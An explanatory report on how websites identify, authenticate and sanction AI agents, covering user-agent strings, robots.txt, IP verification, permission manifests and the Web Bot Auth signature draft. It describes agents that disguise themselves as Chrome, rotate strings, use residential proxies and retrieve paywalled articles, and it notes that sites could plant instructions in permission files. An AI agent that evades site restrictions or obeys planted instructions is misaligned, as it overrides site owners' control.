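# Identifying and sanctioning AI agents on online platforms

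## What does a platform see when an agent arrives, and whom could it sanction?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions, such as clicking, posting or buying, to reach a goal. Agents now act on ordinary websites through the same pages and forms that people use, often without an arrangement with the platform (the company or organisation that runs the site). A platform may welcome their business, or it may want to slow agents down, charge them or keep them out. To respond in any of these ways, it needs to know something about its visitor, and it needs to know more once an agent has done damage, such as flooding a forum or ordering goods that nobody wanted.

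Punishing the agent itself achieves little. It has no legal standing, and Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, add that agents by default keep no memory between sessions and that many copies of the same model can run at once. So the platform has to look for a person or company behind the agent, and the traces it holds may not lead to one. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare the problem with linking cars to their drivers, which is done through number plates and registries. No such registry covers the agents on the web.

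### The parties behind one click

The user is the person the agent acts for. The operator deploys and runs the agent. The agent developer built the product, which consists of the browser, the loop that shows each page to the model, and the tools the model may call. The model vendor supplies the model. If the agent does not run on the user's own computer, a hosting provider supplies the machine. A network provider always carries the traffic and gives the agent an internet address. Many sites also use an intermediary such as Cloudflare, a content delivery network that relays and filters traffic for a large share of the web.

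One company can hold several of these roles at once. With ChatGPT agent, OpenAI is model vendor, agent developer and operator, and the user only types a request. But Cloudflare's directory entry, *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent*, lists the agent's access as "intermediary", the label for bots that end users can control. With OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, the roles are divided differently. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) tested it on their laptops for *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*. They were both user and operator, their university provided the network, an open-source project had written the agent, and Anthropic had made the model.

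Which of these people could have made the agent behave differently depends on what it did. An operator can tell an agent to post less often, but the developer would probably have to fix an agent that clicks through warnings. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an article on the European Union's AI Act, argues that some controls belong with the model vendor because limits on prohibited content work more reliably inside the model than in each product built on it. It concedes that vendors cannot foresee every risk that arises once someone connects their model to particular tools. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), each party in the chain sees only its own part of the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds no legal regime yet that divides responsibility among model provider, framework vendor, tool operator, deployer and human reviewer.

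### One order at one shop

Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy a kettle on Amazon. *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), an opinion from the federal appeals court in the western United States, describes how one such agent works. Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, runs on the customer's computer and has an optional agent called the Assistant. The Assistant takes screenshots of the Amazon page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate. The browser then requests the next page from Amazon, and the purchase goes through the customer's account.

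To Amazon, this exchange looks much like any other sale. The table shows what a shop receives and how the answer to "whose agent is it?" changes if the agent runs in a data centre instead.

| What the shop receives | Agent on the user's computer: points to | Agent in a data centre: points to |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | The user's internet provider and, through it, a household or office | The hosting provider, or the owner of a relay |
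| Details of the encrypted connection | The maker of the browser | The maker of the browser or automation software |
| User-agent string (text by which a program names itself) | Whatever name the developer chose to send | Whatever name the developer chose to send |
| Account | The user | The user, if the agent logs in |
| Payment card and delivery address | The cardholder and the recipient | The cardholder and the recipient |

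A network address is limited evidence of who is using an agent. Chan and colleagues point out that addresses can change and that several people can share one. When an agent runs in a data centre, the address may not help at all. Fayolle and colleagues saw every visit from ChatGPT Agent arrive from Cloudflare's infrastructure in the European Union, while the cloud versions of BrowserUse and Skyvern reached the researchers' test sites through 35 and 34 separate networks, respectively. Both of those products advertise residential proxies, which relay traffic through home internet connections, so a shop that traced such an address would find a household that had no part in the order.

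Before any page loads, the browser sends an unencrypted greeting that lists the encryption methods it supports, and the contents and order of that list are characteristic of the software. But an agent that drives ordinary Chrome sends Chrome's greeting. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, produced the same greetings as a person using that version of Chrome. Many browsing agents also send a generic user-agent string because they use a browser built on Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, *FP-Agent*, 2026). A site can also record how its visitor behaves. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) describes a system that logs the timing of requests and actions inside the page alongside the technical traces. These records may reveal which product is at work, but not the name of anyone who uses it.

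The account and the card are far better evidence, and they point to the customer. Perplexity guides the Assistant around the shop, but its servers exchange data with the customer's computer and never contact Amazon's directly, so Amazon doesn't see an address belonging to Perplexity. Amazon's central complaint was that Perplexity had chosen not to send a user-agent string that would reveal the agent and let Amazon block it. The appeals court concluded that, on the record before it, the customer and not Perplexity "accesses" Amazon's computers. It left Amazon free to regulate its customers through its terms of service. Amazon therefore has good evidence about the customer, who can switch the Assistant off but cannot redesign it.

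### Five kinds of automated visitor

Not everything that AI companies send to websites resembles the kettle-buyer, and the differences matter for what a site can learn.

Crawlers collect pages in bulk. OpenAI runs GPTBot to gather training material and OAI-SearchBot to supply search results in ChatGPT, and it publishes a name and a list of network addresses for each. The company that runs a crawler decides where it goes, and no user requests a particular visit. A crawler of public pages also has no account. Crawlers are the easy case because any sanction against GPTBot falls on OpenAI, provided that the visitor really is GPTBot.

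Page fetchers retrieve web pages so that a chatbot can answer a user's question. When someone asks ChatGPT about a product, a program called ChatGPT-User fetches the page. Cloudflare's *Bot reference* lists Claude-User and Perplexity-User as Anthropic's and Perplexity's equivalents. The site can see which company the fetcher belongs to, but not who asked the question. OpenAI warns that robots.txt, the file in which a site states which programs may fetch what, may not apply to these visits because a person started them. Google takes the same position on fetches that its users request.

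Cloud browsing agents control a real browser on a remote machine and can fill in forms and log in. ChatGPT agent is one, and Google has a user-agent string, Google-Agent, for agents on its own infrastructure. A site sees the hosting provider's address, the service's name if the developer chooses to send it, and an account once the agent logs in. Many users share the same service, so most of what the site sees is the same for all of them. Cloudflare (2026) puts page fetchers and browsing agents into a single category, "Agent", separate from "Search" and "Training". Having three categories makes settings simple for site owners, but it treats a program that reads one page the same as one that can make a purchase.

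Browsing agents that run on the user's own machine expose the user's IP address and, often, the user's existing logins. *Mind the Web* (2025) separates agents that run as an extension in the user's existing browser from agents that open a clean browser on the same computer. An extension can act in any open session. A clean browser starts with no saved logins, though the agent can sign in during the task. Extensions are harder for a shop to deal with because the agent may take over halfway through a visit that the customer began by hand.

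Finally, some agents have their own accounts. An operator registers the agent on a forum or a code-sharing site, and the account links to whatever details the operator gave at sign-up, which may be only an email address. Some platforms are built for agents to talk to one another. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that an agent on such a platform may pick up harmful strategies from thousands of others, so that nobody can trace its actions to any one person's choices. It proposes looking at the platform as well, because its owner decided to let agents interact without moderation.

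### Declaring, authenticating, attributing, authorising

Much confusion about agent identity comes from treating four separate tasks as one. An agent declares an identity when it sends a name, as GPTBot does in its user-agent string. PPC Land, a marketing news site, points out that a site that trusts this string alone will admit any scraper that uses the name. Authentication means checking that the claimed identity is true. A site can check a visitor claiming to be GPTBot by comparing its IP address with OpenAI's published list, which in August 2026 held 21 blocks of addresses, most of them in Microsoft's cloud.

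Digital signatures are a sturdier way to authenticate. A program generates two long numbers together, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that the owner publishes. The owner uses the private key to compute a signature that fits only one message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. Deriving the private key from the public one would take an impractical amount of computing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, a help page for site owners, describes how an agent uses this method. The cloud browser signs each request, and the site checks the signature with a public key it fetches from an address at chatgpt.com. The check proves that whoever holds the private key signed the request. The site can conclude that the holder is OpenAI only because OpenAI controls chatgpt.com.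 Anyone can generate a new pair of keys quickly and for free, so a key is valuable only for the reputation or permissions that others have attached to it.

An agent can declare one identity and authenticate another in the same request. When the programmer Simon Willison inspected what ChatGPT agent sent in August 2025, the user-agent string was Chrome's, but a separate signed part of the request named chatgpt.com.

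Attribution connects an action to the party responsible for it. A valid signature from chatgpt.com attributes a request to OpenAI's service but doesn't show which user was behind it. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) raises this problem, noting that agents act for millions of people but servers see only the intermediaries, not the people behind them. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports one remedy, a scrambled user number that lets a site act against a single account behind a shared agent. A platform can attribute more from a login, but Chan and colleagues note that some services know their users only by a pseudonym.

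Authorisation is permission to do a particular thing, and the kettle-buying agent needs it from both the customer and the platform. The trial judge in the Amazon case found that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". That dispute could arise even if everyone's identity was known. The customer's permission also has limits, which might be a single kettle. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that whoever deploys an agent enforce such limits with spending ceilings, lists of approved sellers and human sign-off above a threshold. Proof of identity cannot replace these controls because, as Otsuka and colleagues note, a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do, since the same model can respond differently to the same input.

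### The available sanctions, and a test for them

A sanction is any cost that someone imposes in response to an agent's conduct. Six recur, and the platform controls only some of them.

- Refusing a request. The site, or a filter in front of it, returns an error instead of the page. Sites that join Cloudflare from 15 September 2026 do this by default to "Agent" traffic on pages with advertisements.
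- Blocking a network. The site turns away every visitor from an address, a range of addresses or a whole data centre.
- Banning an account, which ends the access of whoever registered it.
- Removal from an allowlist, a register of agents that a site or an intermediary lets through. If the intermediary keeps the list, many sites may close at once.
- Cutting off the model. The vendor ends the operator's access to the model that drives the agent; a platform can only ask for this.
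- Legal action against the user, the operator or the developer.

A sanction changes an agent's behaviour, rather than only interrupting it, when it falls on someone who can change that behaviour and is worse for them than starting again under a new identity. A sanction that meets neither condition may still be worth imposing, because a refused request does no harm on that visit, but the platform should expect to refuse the next one as well.

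The kettle example shows that a platform may be able to identify one party but need to sanction another to change how an agent behaves. If Amazon bans the customer's account, the customer loses an order history and saved payment details and may well stop using the Assistant on Amazon, but the Assistant goes on shopping in the same way for everybody else. Blocking the Assistant would affect Perplexity, which can change the product, but the block works only while Amazon can recognise the Assistant. Amazon did at first identify and block it. The two companies still dispute whether Perplexity then knowingly altered the user-agent string, a change that takes one line of text.

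## How do agents declare themselves now, and how many do?

The line of text at issue between Amazon and Perplexity is the User-Agent header. A browser or bot sends a few lines of technical detail, called headers, with each page request. According to MDN's *User-Agent*, a reference page for web developers, this header lets a server identify the application, its vendor, its version and the operating system. Chrome on a Mac sends a string that begins with "Mozilla/5.0", lists the operating system and some other technical names, and ends with "Chrome/149.0.0.0 Safari/537.36".

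The names in it include two of Chrome's rivals, Safari and Mozilla (the maker of Firefox). Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a former Mozilla employee, explains why. Many sites search the string for the name of a browser they know and switch off features if they don't find one. Each new browser has therefore added the names of its predecessors, which made user-agent strings unreliable long before AI agents existed.

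A crawler can declare itself by adding its name to its user-agent string. GPTBot's string ends with "compatible; GPTBot/1.4" and the address of a page about the bot. The version number was still 1.3 in May 2026, and OpenAI warns that it may change again, so a site should search for the name rather than the whole string.

### How robots.txt uses the name

Sites address crawlers by these names in robots.txt. Martijn Koster devised the format in 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, later published a formal version, RFC 9309. A shop's file might read:

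```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /checkout/
```

Koster, Illyes and colleagues' *Robots Exclusion Protocol* sets out what a crawler should do with such a file. The crawler should look for its own name, ignoring capitalization, and obey the rules beneath it. If its name is missing, it should obey the group marked with an asterisk, and if that group is missing too, it may visit the whole site. When one rule allows a page and another forbids it, the crawler should follow the rule that matches more of the page's address. GPTBot would therefore stay off this shop's site, while OAI-SearchBot could read everything except the checkout.

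The crawler does all of this itself. The shop's server only supplies the file, so the standard warns that its rules "are not a form of access authorization". It also points out that listing a private page in robots.txt makes the page's location public. Keeping visitors out requires a password or a filter.

The shop also has to know a crawler's name to write a rule for it alone, and the rule works only if the crawler obeys robots.txt. Google says that its common crawlers, such as Googlebot, always obey robots.txt when they crawl automatically, but Google-Agent generally ignores it because it acts at a user's request. A "Disallow" rule for Google-Agent would therefore probably have no effect. The shop could still filter requests by that name on its own server, provided that the name is genuine.

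### Checking a visitor that says it is Google's

Google introduced the Google-Agent user agent in March 2026, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Adds Google-Agent User Agent* (2026). Anyone can copy that name, so if the shop finds it in its logs, it may want to check the IP address the request came from.

Google publishes the blocks of addresses these agents use in a file named user-triggered-agents.json. A block written as 192.0.2.0/24, for example, covers the 256 addresses that begin with 192.0.2. A request from an address in a listed block came from Google's infrastructure. If the address isn't in any listed block, somebody else is using the name and the shop can refuse the request.

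Google also describes a check that uses the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses, instead of a list. In Google's example for Googlebot, the site looks up the name for the address 66.249.66.1 and gets crawl-66-249-66-1.googlebot.com. It then looks up that name and confirms that it leads back to 66.249.66.1. The second lookup is necessary because whoever controls an address can attach any name to it, including one that ends in googlebot.com, but only Google can make a googlebot.com name point to a particular address.

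Both methods verify only an address, not the party using it. One of Google's lists, for example, covers addresses that carry requests from features on its cloud customers' sites, such as a page that loads a news feed when a reader asks for it. Those addresses resolve to a googleusercontent.com name, which, under Google's instructions, counts as proof that a request is from Google, even though the request began on a customer's site. A cloud provider can also rent an address to a new customer after another gives it up, and a site with an old copy of a list would then trust the new customer as if it were the old one.

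More seriously, these checks work only when a scraper claims to be a particular bot. They can expose one that falsely calls itself GPTBot, but if it sends Chrome's user-agent string, the site has no list of IP addresses to check it against, because people use Chrome from everywhere.

The Chrome string may also be accurate. In October 2025 Willison found that ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent, sent the same string as the latest Chrome on a Mac. HUMAN Security, a company that sells bot detection, found that the part of Atlas that loads pages handles commands from a person and from the agent in the same way, so websites can't tell them apart. Atlas is a separate product, so OpenAI could give it its own name in the string. But in January 2026 Google added an agent to Chrome itself (Bloomberg, *Google Chrome's AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users*, 2026). When that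 agent compares hotel prices, the Chrome string is accurate, because the header describes the software and has no standard place to record who is operating it.

### Thirty agents at the end of 2025

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best count of how many agents declare themselves. It catalogued 30 prominent general-purpose agents as of 31 December 2025: 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 tools for automating business tasks. It reported the following figures on how these agents behave toward websites.

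| What public information showed | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Developer documents no default practice of disclosing that the agent is an AI | 21 |
| Developer makes no clear statement on robots.txt, CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to stop bots) or methods of web access | 16 |
| Developer publishes a stable user-agent string and address ranges | 7 |
| Developer states that its crawlers respect robots.txt | 6 |
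| Agent uses a Chrome-like string and a home or local address | 6 |
| Agent signs its requests cryptographically | 1 |

ChatGPT Agent is the only one that signs its requests. By contrast, the developer of Browser Use advertises that its agent gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human".

These counts cover only what developers have written down. Staufer and colleagues read documentation, websites and papers and tried some demos, but they did not run the agents against a server to see what requests they sent. They invited every developer to correct its entry, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Their summary of the first row, "most agents do not disclose their AI nature", therefore goes further than their method allows, because an agent may declare itself without its developer documenting it. At least 17 of the 30 agents, the largest group, have no published means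 of checking them and do not explicitly imitate a person's browser, so a site owner can't learn from public documents what to expect from them.

The figures don't measure traffic either. One popular browser agent might account for more visits to shops than all 13 business tools, many of which work mainly inside a company's own databases. The snapshot also predates Google-Agent.

Developers can disclose how one product identifies itself but not another. Perplexity publishes user-agent strings for PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User, but the AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry lists no published string for Perplexity's browser. The entry also lists requests that appear to come from the user's home IP address and cites third-party reports that the browser's string matches Chrome's. So the products that can act inside a customer's account are sometimes the least documented.

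### A test with twenty invented websites

*Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026) directly measured the behaviour of chatbots that look things up. These chatbots don't click and buy as agents do, but the same companies often make both.

They registered 20 domains and filled them with fictitious people and businesses. Each page had ten blanks, which the server filled with different details, called canary tokens, for each visitor. One visitor might read that Alice came from New York, and another that she came from Los Angeles. If a chatbot later said that Alice was from Los Angeles, it must have got the page through the second visitor. The researchers treated each combination of user-agent string and network as a separate visitor, and each site had an average of 592 visitors over the study.

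After two months, in March and April 2026, the researchers asked 22 chatbots about the invented people and firms. They linked a chatbot to a visitor only if at least two details matched. Each detail came from a pool of at least 1,000 values, so the chance of two details matching a given visitor's by accident was about one in a million. They also threw out matches on numbers, because a chatbot may round a figure or mention a year for some other reason.

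Eighteen of the 22 chatbots repeated details from the sites. Many got them through crawlers with published names, such as OpenAI's OAI-SearchBot and Amazon's Amazonbot. Six used at least one visitor with an ordinary browser's string: Baidu's ERNIE, xAI's Grok, Moonshot AI's Kimi, Alibaba's Qwen, Reka and Upstage's Solar. Solar's information came only through such visitors, and Kimi's came through so many different browser strings that Seiden and colleagues suspect the strings were rotated to avoid detection. The method connects a chatbot with a visitor but does not show who ran the visitor. It could have been the chatbot's company or a scraping firm that company hired.

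About half of the 18 chatbots returned text that a site had served to a search engine's crawler, and in several cases the search engine belonged to another company. Claude's answers contained details served to Brave's crawler, and its use of Brave was already public. Perplexity's and Qwen's answers contained details served to Googlebot, a connection neither company had disclosed. The researchers confirmed that those Googlebot visits came from Google's network and concluded that the chatbots were using search results, not impersonating Googlebot. A site owner who wants to keep text out of such a chatbot may therefore have to leave the search engine too, which is impractical for most businesses.

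The researchers then took ten sites offline and gave the other ten a robots.txt file that disallowed all crawlers. Over the following two weeks, 12 of the 18 chatbots kept returning content from both groups. According to Seiden and colleagues, only DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai stopped for both groups.

The experiment doesn't prove that chatbots ignore robots.txt. The crawlers had already copied the pages, with permission, before the file was added, and a chatbot can answer from a stored copy without visiting the site again. This is clearly what happened with the offline sites. The researchers did see slightly more user-agent strings from the sites with robots.txt than from the offline ones, which would fit with some crawlers disregarding the file, but they don't draw that conclusion. To settle the question, they would have had to test a site that had the file from its first day, which they didn't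 do. They did establish that adding robots.txt doesn't withdraw pages already copied, so it may come too late for an owner who adds it after discovering a problem.

### Why developers leave the name out

Visitors that declare themselves are the easiest to block. *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* describes a test in which Columbia Journalism Review reporters asked ChatGPT and Perplexity, in their ordinary interfaces, for the full text of a subscriber-only article in the *MIT Technology Review*. Both replied that they could not get it because the magazine had blocked their companies' crawlers. The reporters then gave the same instruction to the same companies' browsers, Atlas and Comet, and both retrieved the full nine-thousand-word article. One reason for the difference was that the magazine could recognise the crawlers by name, while Atlas's agent looked like a person using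 Chrome.

Traffic data offer weaker support. *How OpenAI Became the Majority Player*, an analysis by the content delivery network Akamai, reports that Akamai's customers block or slow ChatGPT-User far more often than GPTBot or OAI-SearchBot. Sites therefore do act against a fetcher that declares itself. But all three bots declare themselves, so the comparison cannot show how declaring affects the way sites treat a bot, and Akamai attributes the difference to how often fetchers make requests.

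A developer with nothing to hide may still send Chrome's string, because a site that doesn't recognise a browser may serve it a broken page. Vivaldi and Brave, which are built on the same open-source base as Chrome, send Chrome's string much of the time for this reason. Educated Guesswork argues that Perplexity did no more than these browsers did, and that Amazon's phrase "falsely identifies" makes an ordinary practice sound sinister.

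The blog also argues from principle that a browser is the user's agent in the old sense of the word, because it works for the person who installed it. On this view, that person may block advertisements, change the fonts or have a machine read the page aloud without asking the site, and may let an AI model do the clicking too. If Amazon's terms can oblige an AI browser to announce itself so that Amazon can refuse it, another site's terms could do the same to a browser with an ad blocker. Perplexity has made a similar case for ignoring robots.txt on user-driven visits, saying that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant".

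This is persuasive for an agent that does one errand for one customer, but less so where the developer has purposes of its own. Educated Guesswork concedes that a company could relay requests that no customer made through its customers' browsers, and suggests that most technologists would then say the company was visiting the site. A site that receives Chrome's string cannot tell these requests from a customer's errand. The demand for honest names is also much easier to defend for crawlers. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* calls on well-intentioned crawlers to use a unique name and give contact details in case something goes wrong. One can accept that and still hold that a browser need not do the same. The hard cases are agents like Comet, which run in the customer's browser but take their instructions from a model on the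 developer's servers.

### Telling agents the rules

If agents hide because sites refuse them on sight, sites could try offering them terms of access. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a site put these in a file called agent-permissions.json, stored at a standard location like robots.txt. A single page can also link to its own file, which overrides the general one.

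The new file would govern what an agent does on a page, whereas robots.txt can only open or close parts of a site. Its most precise rules allow, forbid or set conditions on an action, such as clicking or submitting a form, for particular buttons or links. In one example, an agent may click "Post" at most ten times an hour. In another, it must ask a human before it follows any link. A second type of rule, written in plain English, covers conduct that isn't tied to a single button. For example, an agent must not send users direct messages, or must add "_bot" to its username when it opens an account. The file can also direct agents to an interface built for programs, which is usually more reliable than the site's pages.

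Software can enforce the precise rules on the agent's side. The program that controls the browser checks each click against the file before carrying it out, so a forbidden click never reaches the site. Marro and colleagues wrote a software library that reads the file and supports these checks, along with a tool that drafts a file from an owner's instructions. The rules in English go into the model's prompt, and the model might not follow them. A malicious site could also use these rules to slip its own instructions to the agent, so Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat the file's contents with the same suspicion as any other text from the web.

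Nothing in the proposal forces an agent to read the file. The proposal relies on the expectation that "many agents would be compliant if given the opportunity", as the big search crawlers are with robots.txt. According to the proposal, that decision would rest largely with the maintainers of the frameworks people use to build agents. If a popular framework checked the file by default, each operator would have to deliberately switch the check off to break the rules. Focusing on maintainers is sensible because one maintainer can change the behaviour of thousands of agents whose operators no site could trace.

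Search engines are a limited precedent because they need the goodwill of the sites they list. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that scrapers, which want as much data as they can get, often ignore robots.txt, and that sites funded by advertising have little reason to welcome even well-behaved agents. In other cases, they envisage rewarding compliant agents with fewer blocks and CAPTCHAs, while sites reserve their defences for rule-breakers. But a site can't always spot a rule-breaker without knowing which of its visitors are agents. The limit of ten posts an hour doesn't apply to people, so when an account with Chrome's user-agent string posts for the eleventh time within an hour, the site still has to work out whether a person is posting.

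## How does Web Bot Auth prove which service sent a request?

Web Bot Auth is a draft internet standard that lets bots and agents sign their web requests so that a site can check which service sent them. The signed header that Willison found in ChatGPT agent's requests, next to a Chrome user-agent string, follows this standard. Because the signature is part of the request, it works from any IP address, and the service can keep a Chrome user-agent string so that pages load properly. The service and the site don't have to arrange anything with each other beforehand.

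### From a general standard to a draft for bots

The signing method comes from HTTP Message Signatures, a general standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published as RFC 9421 in February 2024. HTTP is the protocol browsers and servers use to exchange requests and pages. *Signing HTTP Messages* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2020), an early version of the standard, described how to sign selected parts of a message, so that a content delivery network can alter the other parts in transit without invalidating the signature.

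RFC 9421 does not specify how a site should find the public key of a service it has never dealt with. In April 2025, Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare proposed a method in two drafts. The first set a standard location for publishing keys and added a header, Signature-Agent, that points to it. The second explained how crawlers would use both. Meunier (2025) brought the drafts and a working demonstration to the IETF's HTTP group in May. The second draft then had only "informational" status, so it would have described a practice without becoming a standard.

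The IETF set up a working group on the subject in October 2025. According to the minutes of its meeting in Montréal on 4 November (IETF (2025)), three participants objected to the drafts and asked the group to define the problem first. One of them, Brian Campbell, preferred a less resource-intensive method called mutual TLS, in which the client proves its identity while setting up the encrypted connection. Another participant expected the effect on the web as a whole to be negative. The chairs skipped the detailed presentations and returned to discussing the group's purpose.

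The group adopted the proposal on 1 September 2026. By then Sandor Major of Google had joined as co-author, and the two drafts had become one document, Meunier and Major's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), which is intended to become a formal standard. The draft is behind schedule. The group's charter page, IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, lists April 2026 for submitting finished specifications for approval and August 2026 for a guide to running the system. In early September the adopted draft was still at version 00 and had not been submitted for approval. It expires on 5 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

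Companies began signing requests while the standard was still a draft. OpenAI started signing its agent's requests on 25 July 2025, according to DataDome, a company that sells bot detection. The draft has changed since then, and not all requests match the current version. It requires a label before the address in the Signature-Agent header. Google sends one, but OpenAI's help page still shows the older form without a label. Sites may accept both forms.

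### One signed request

In Meunier and Major's example, an agent asks the site origin.example.com for a page. Its request carries three extra headers: Signature-Agent, Signature-Input and Signature. Each header's value begins with the label "sig", which shows that the three belong together if a request has more than one signature.

| Part of the request | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
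| Signature-Agent | https://signer.example.com | Where the service publishes its public keys |
| Signature-Input: covered components | @authority, signature-agent | The parts of the request that the signature protects: the site's domain name and the Signature-Agent header |
| Signature-Input: created | 1700000000 | Time of signing, in seconds since the start of 1970 (22:13:20 UTC on 14 November 2023) |
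| Signature-Input: expires | 1700011111 | Time after which the site should refuse the signature (three hours, five minutes and eleven seconds later) |
| Signature-Input: keyid | ba3e64== | A thumbprint, or short code computed from the public key itself |
| Signature-Input: tag | web-bot-auth | The purpose of the signature |
| Signature | abc== | The signature (a placeholder here; real ones are much longer) |

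To produce the signature, the agent's software first assembles a short text from the covered components:

```
"@authority": origin.example.com
"signature-agent";key="sig": "https://signer.example.com"
"@signature-params": ...
```

The last line, shortened here with dots, repeats the contents of Signature-Input, including both timestamps. The software then computes the signature from this text and the private key. It doesn't send the text with the request, because the site can rebuild it from the headers.

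The public keys are in a file called a key directory. This signer's is at https://signer.example.com/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory, and other services that use the default arrangement put theirs at the same path on their own domains. Each entry holds a public key, its thumbprint and the dates its validity starts and ends. The sample key in the draft is valid for 30 days.

When the request arrives, the site, or an intermediary in front of it, works through these steps:

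1. It reads the three headers. If it can't make sense of them, it may reject the request as malformed.
2. It looks at the tag and may ignore any signature made for another purpose.
3. It searches its stored keys for one that matches both the Signature-Agent address and the keyid. If it has none, it can fetch the directory and look there. It must not follow a redirect to some other address.
4. It rebuilds the text from the request it received and uses the public key to check the signature against it. If anyone has changed the domain name, the Signature-Agent header or the expiry time, the check fails.
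5. It confirms that the signature has not expired.

Meunier and Major distinguish three results. A request can be verified, invalid because a check failed, or unverified because the site couldn't get the information it needed, perhaps because the directory was offline. They recommend treating an unverified signature as one clue among several. Amazon Web Services uses four labels in its web application firewall, a filter that sits in front of a site. These include separate labels for a key past its validity date and a keyid missing from the directory, so a site owner can write a rule for each.

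The signature on the request that Willison inspected in August 2025 covered the domain name, as in the example, and also the page's path and the method (whether the request fetches a page or submits data). It expired after exactly one hour. Its keyid matches an entry in the copy of OpenAI's directory that Castle, another seller of bot detection, published that year. That key was valid until 8 August, four days after the request.

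### Why the address and the key belong together

Step 3 requires two matches because a site that checked only one would be easy to fool. Suppose a scraper's operator generates a key pair and publishes the public key at scraper.example. The scraper visits a shop under that name, and the shop fetches and stores the key. On its next visit, the scraper puts https://chatgpt.com in the Signature-Agent header but signs with the same key. If the shop looks up keys by keyid alone, it will find the stored key, verify the signature, and record a visit from OpenAI. OpenAI couldn't notice this or stop it by changing its keys, because the shop never fetches the directory at chatgpt.com.

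A shop that stores each key under both its address and its keyid has no entry that pairs chatgpt.com with the scraper's key. It fetches OpenAI's directory, doesn't find the key there, and so doesn't attribute the visit to OpenAI.

At the Montréal meeting, Jonathan Hoyland pointed out a related weakness: anyone can copy someone else's public key into their own directory. The copier can't sign anything without the private key, but a directory alone doesn't show that its owner holds the keys in it. The draft therefore recommends that the server also sign the directory once with each key it lists, which only someone with the private keys can do. A site that fetches a directory itself doesn't need this proof, but a site that gets its keys from a list someone else compiled must have it before connecting a request with an address.

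### What a valid signature proves

According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at the given URL signed the covered message. It does not identify the person or company running the agent. Fetching the key directory over an encrypted connection confirms that whoever controls the domain published those keys, but anyone can register a domain, including one that sounds like a well-known company's.

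Even a well-known domain may identify only the supplier of the browser. AWS's AgentCore Browser is a cloud browser that developers rent for their own agents. In a sample request from DataDome, the Signature-Agent address is a long code on an AWS domain, and the request doesn't identify the developer who rented the browser. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), AWS signs with one key for the whole service and plans to introduce keys for individual customers. Until it does, a shop with a complaint about an AgentCore agent will have to ask AWS whose agent it was.

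A signature also doesn't show that an agent is harmless. If a page tricks ChatGPT agent into posting spam, the spam will still arrive with a valid signature from OpenAI. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) compares signed identity to knowing who is at the door without knowing whether to open it.

A signature also doesn't show that the customer or the shop has given permission. The charter excludes authenticating the user, and the draft leaves permission and delegation to other specifications. A request can carry signatures from both an agent and the remote browser it uses, but these don't show that the agent's operator authorised the browser to act.

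### Copied signatures

Someone who copies a signed request can send its signature again, which is called a replay. The signature stays valid until it expires, and it still identifies the original service. How the copier can use it depends on which parts of the request the signature covers.

The draft requires a signature to cover the site's domain name, either alone or as part of the full web address, so a signature copied from one shop won't work at another. But if it covers only the domain name, as in the worked example and in DataDome's sample from AgentCore, someone who copies it can attach it to any request to that shop. A signature from a visit to the kettle page would also pass on a request to submit a review. A signature copied from ChatGPT agent would fail on the review request, because it covers the path and the method. None of these signatures protects the body of the request,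 which holds the text of a review or the quantity in an order. To protect it, the agent has to add a digest (a short code computed from the content) and sign that too. Meunier and Major left this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages and have no body.

Copying a signature is not easy. On the mailing list in April 2025, Dennis Jackson argued that if the connection is encrypted, only parties the site trusts should see the signature. Meunier agreed that encryption reduces the risk. A signature could still leak from the site's own logs or from an intermediary that handles the site's traffic. An operator could also expose a long-lived signature by pasting it into somebody else's tool, which the draft warns against.

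A short lifetime limits how long someone can reuse a copied signature. Meunier and Major recommend at most 24 hours, and OpenAI's signature in Willison's request lasted one hour. Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it does not check for repeats, as Rijo explains. To catch repeats, a site needs the agent to include a nonce, a random value that it uses only once, and must refuse any nonce it has seen before. ChatGPT agent sends one. Checking nonces is laborious for a large network because all its servers must share one up-to-date record of them. Otherwise, the copier can try a different server. The draft lets each site choose whether to check.

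### Changing keys, and losing one

Services should replace their keys from time to time. To do so without interruption, a service adds the new key to its directory, keeps the old one there until it expires and then removes it. Sites still recognise the service because the directory's address doesn't change.

Anyone who steals a service's private key can sign requests as that service. The draft has no way to tell sites that a key is no longer valid, so the service can only remove the key from its directory and wait for sites to fetch the directory again.

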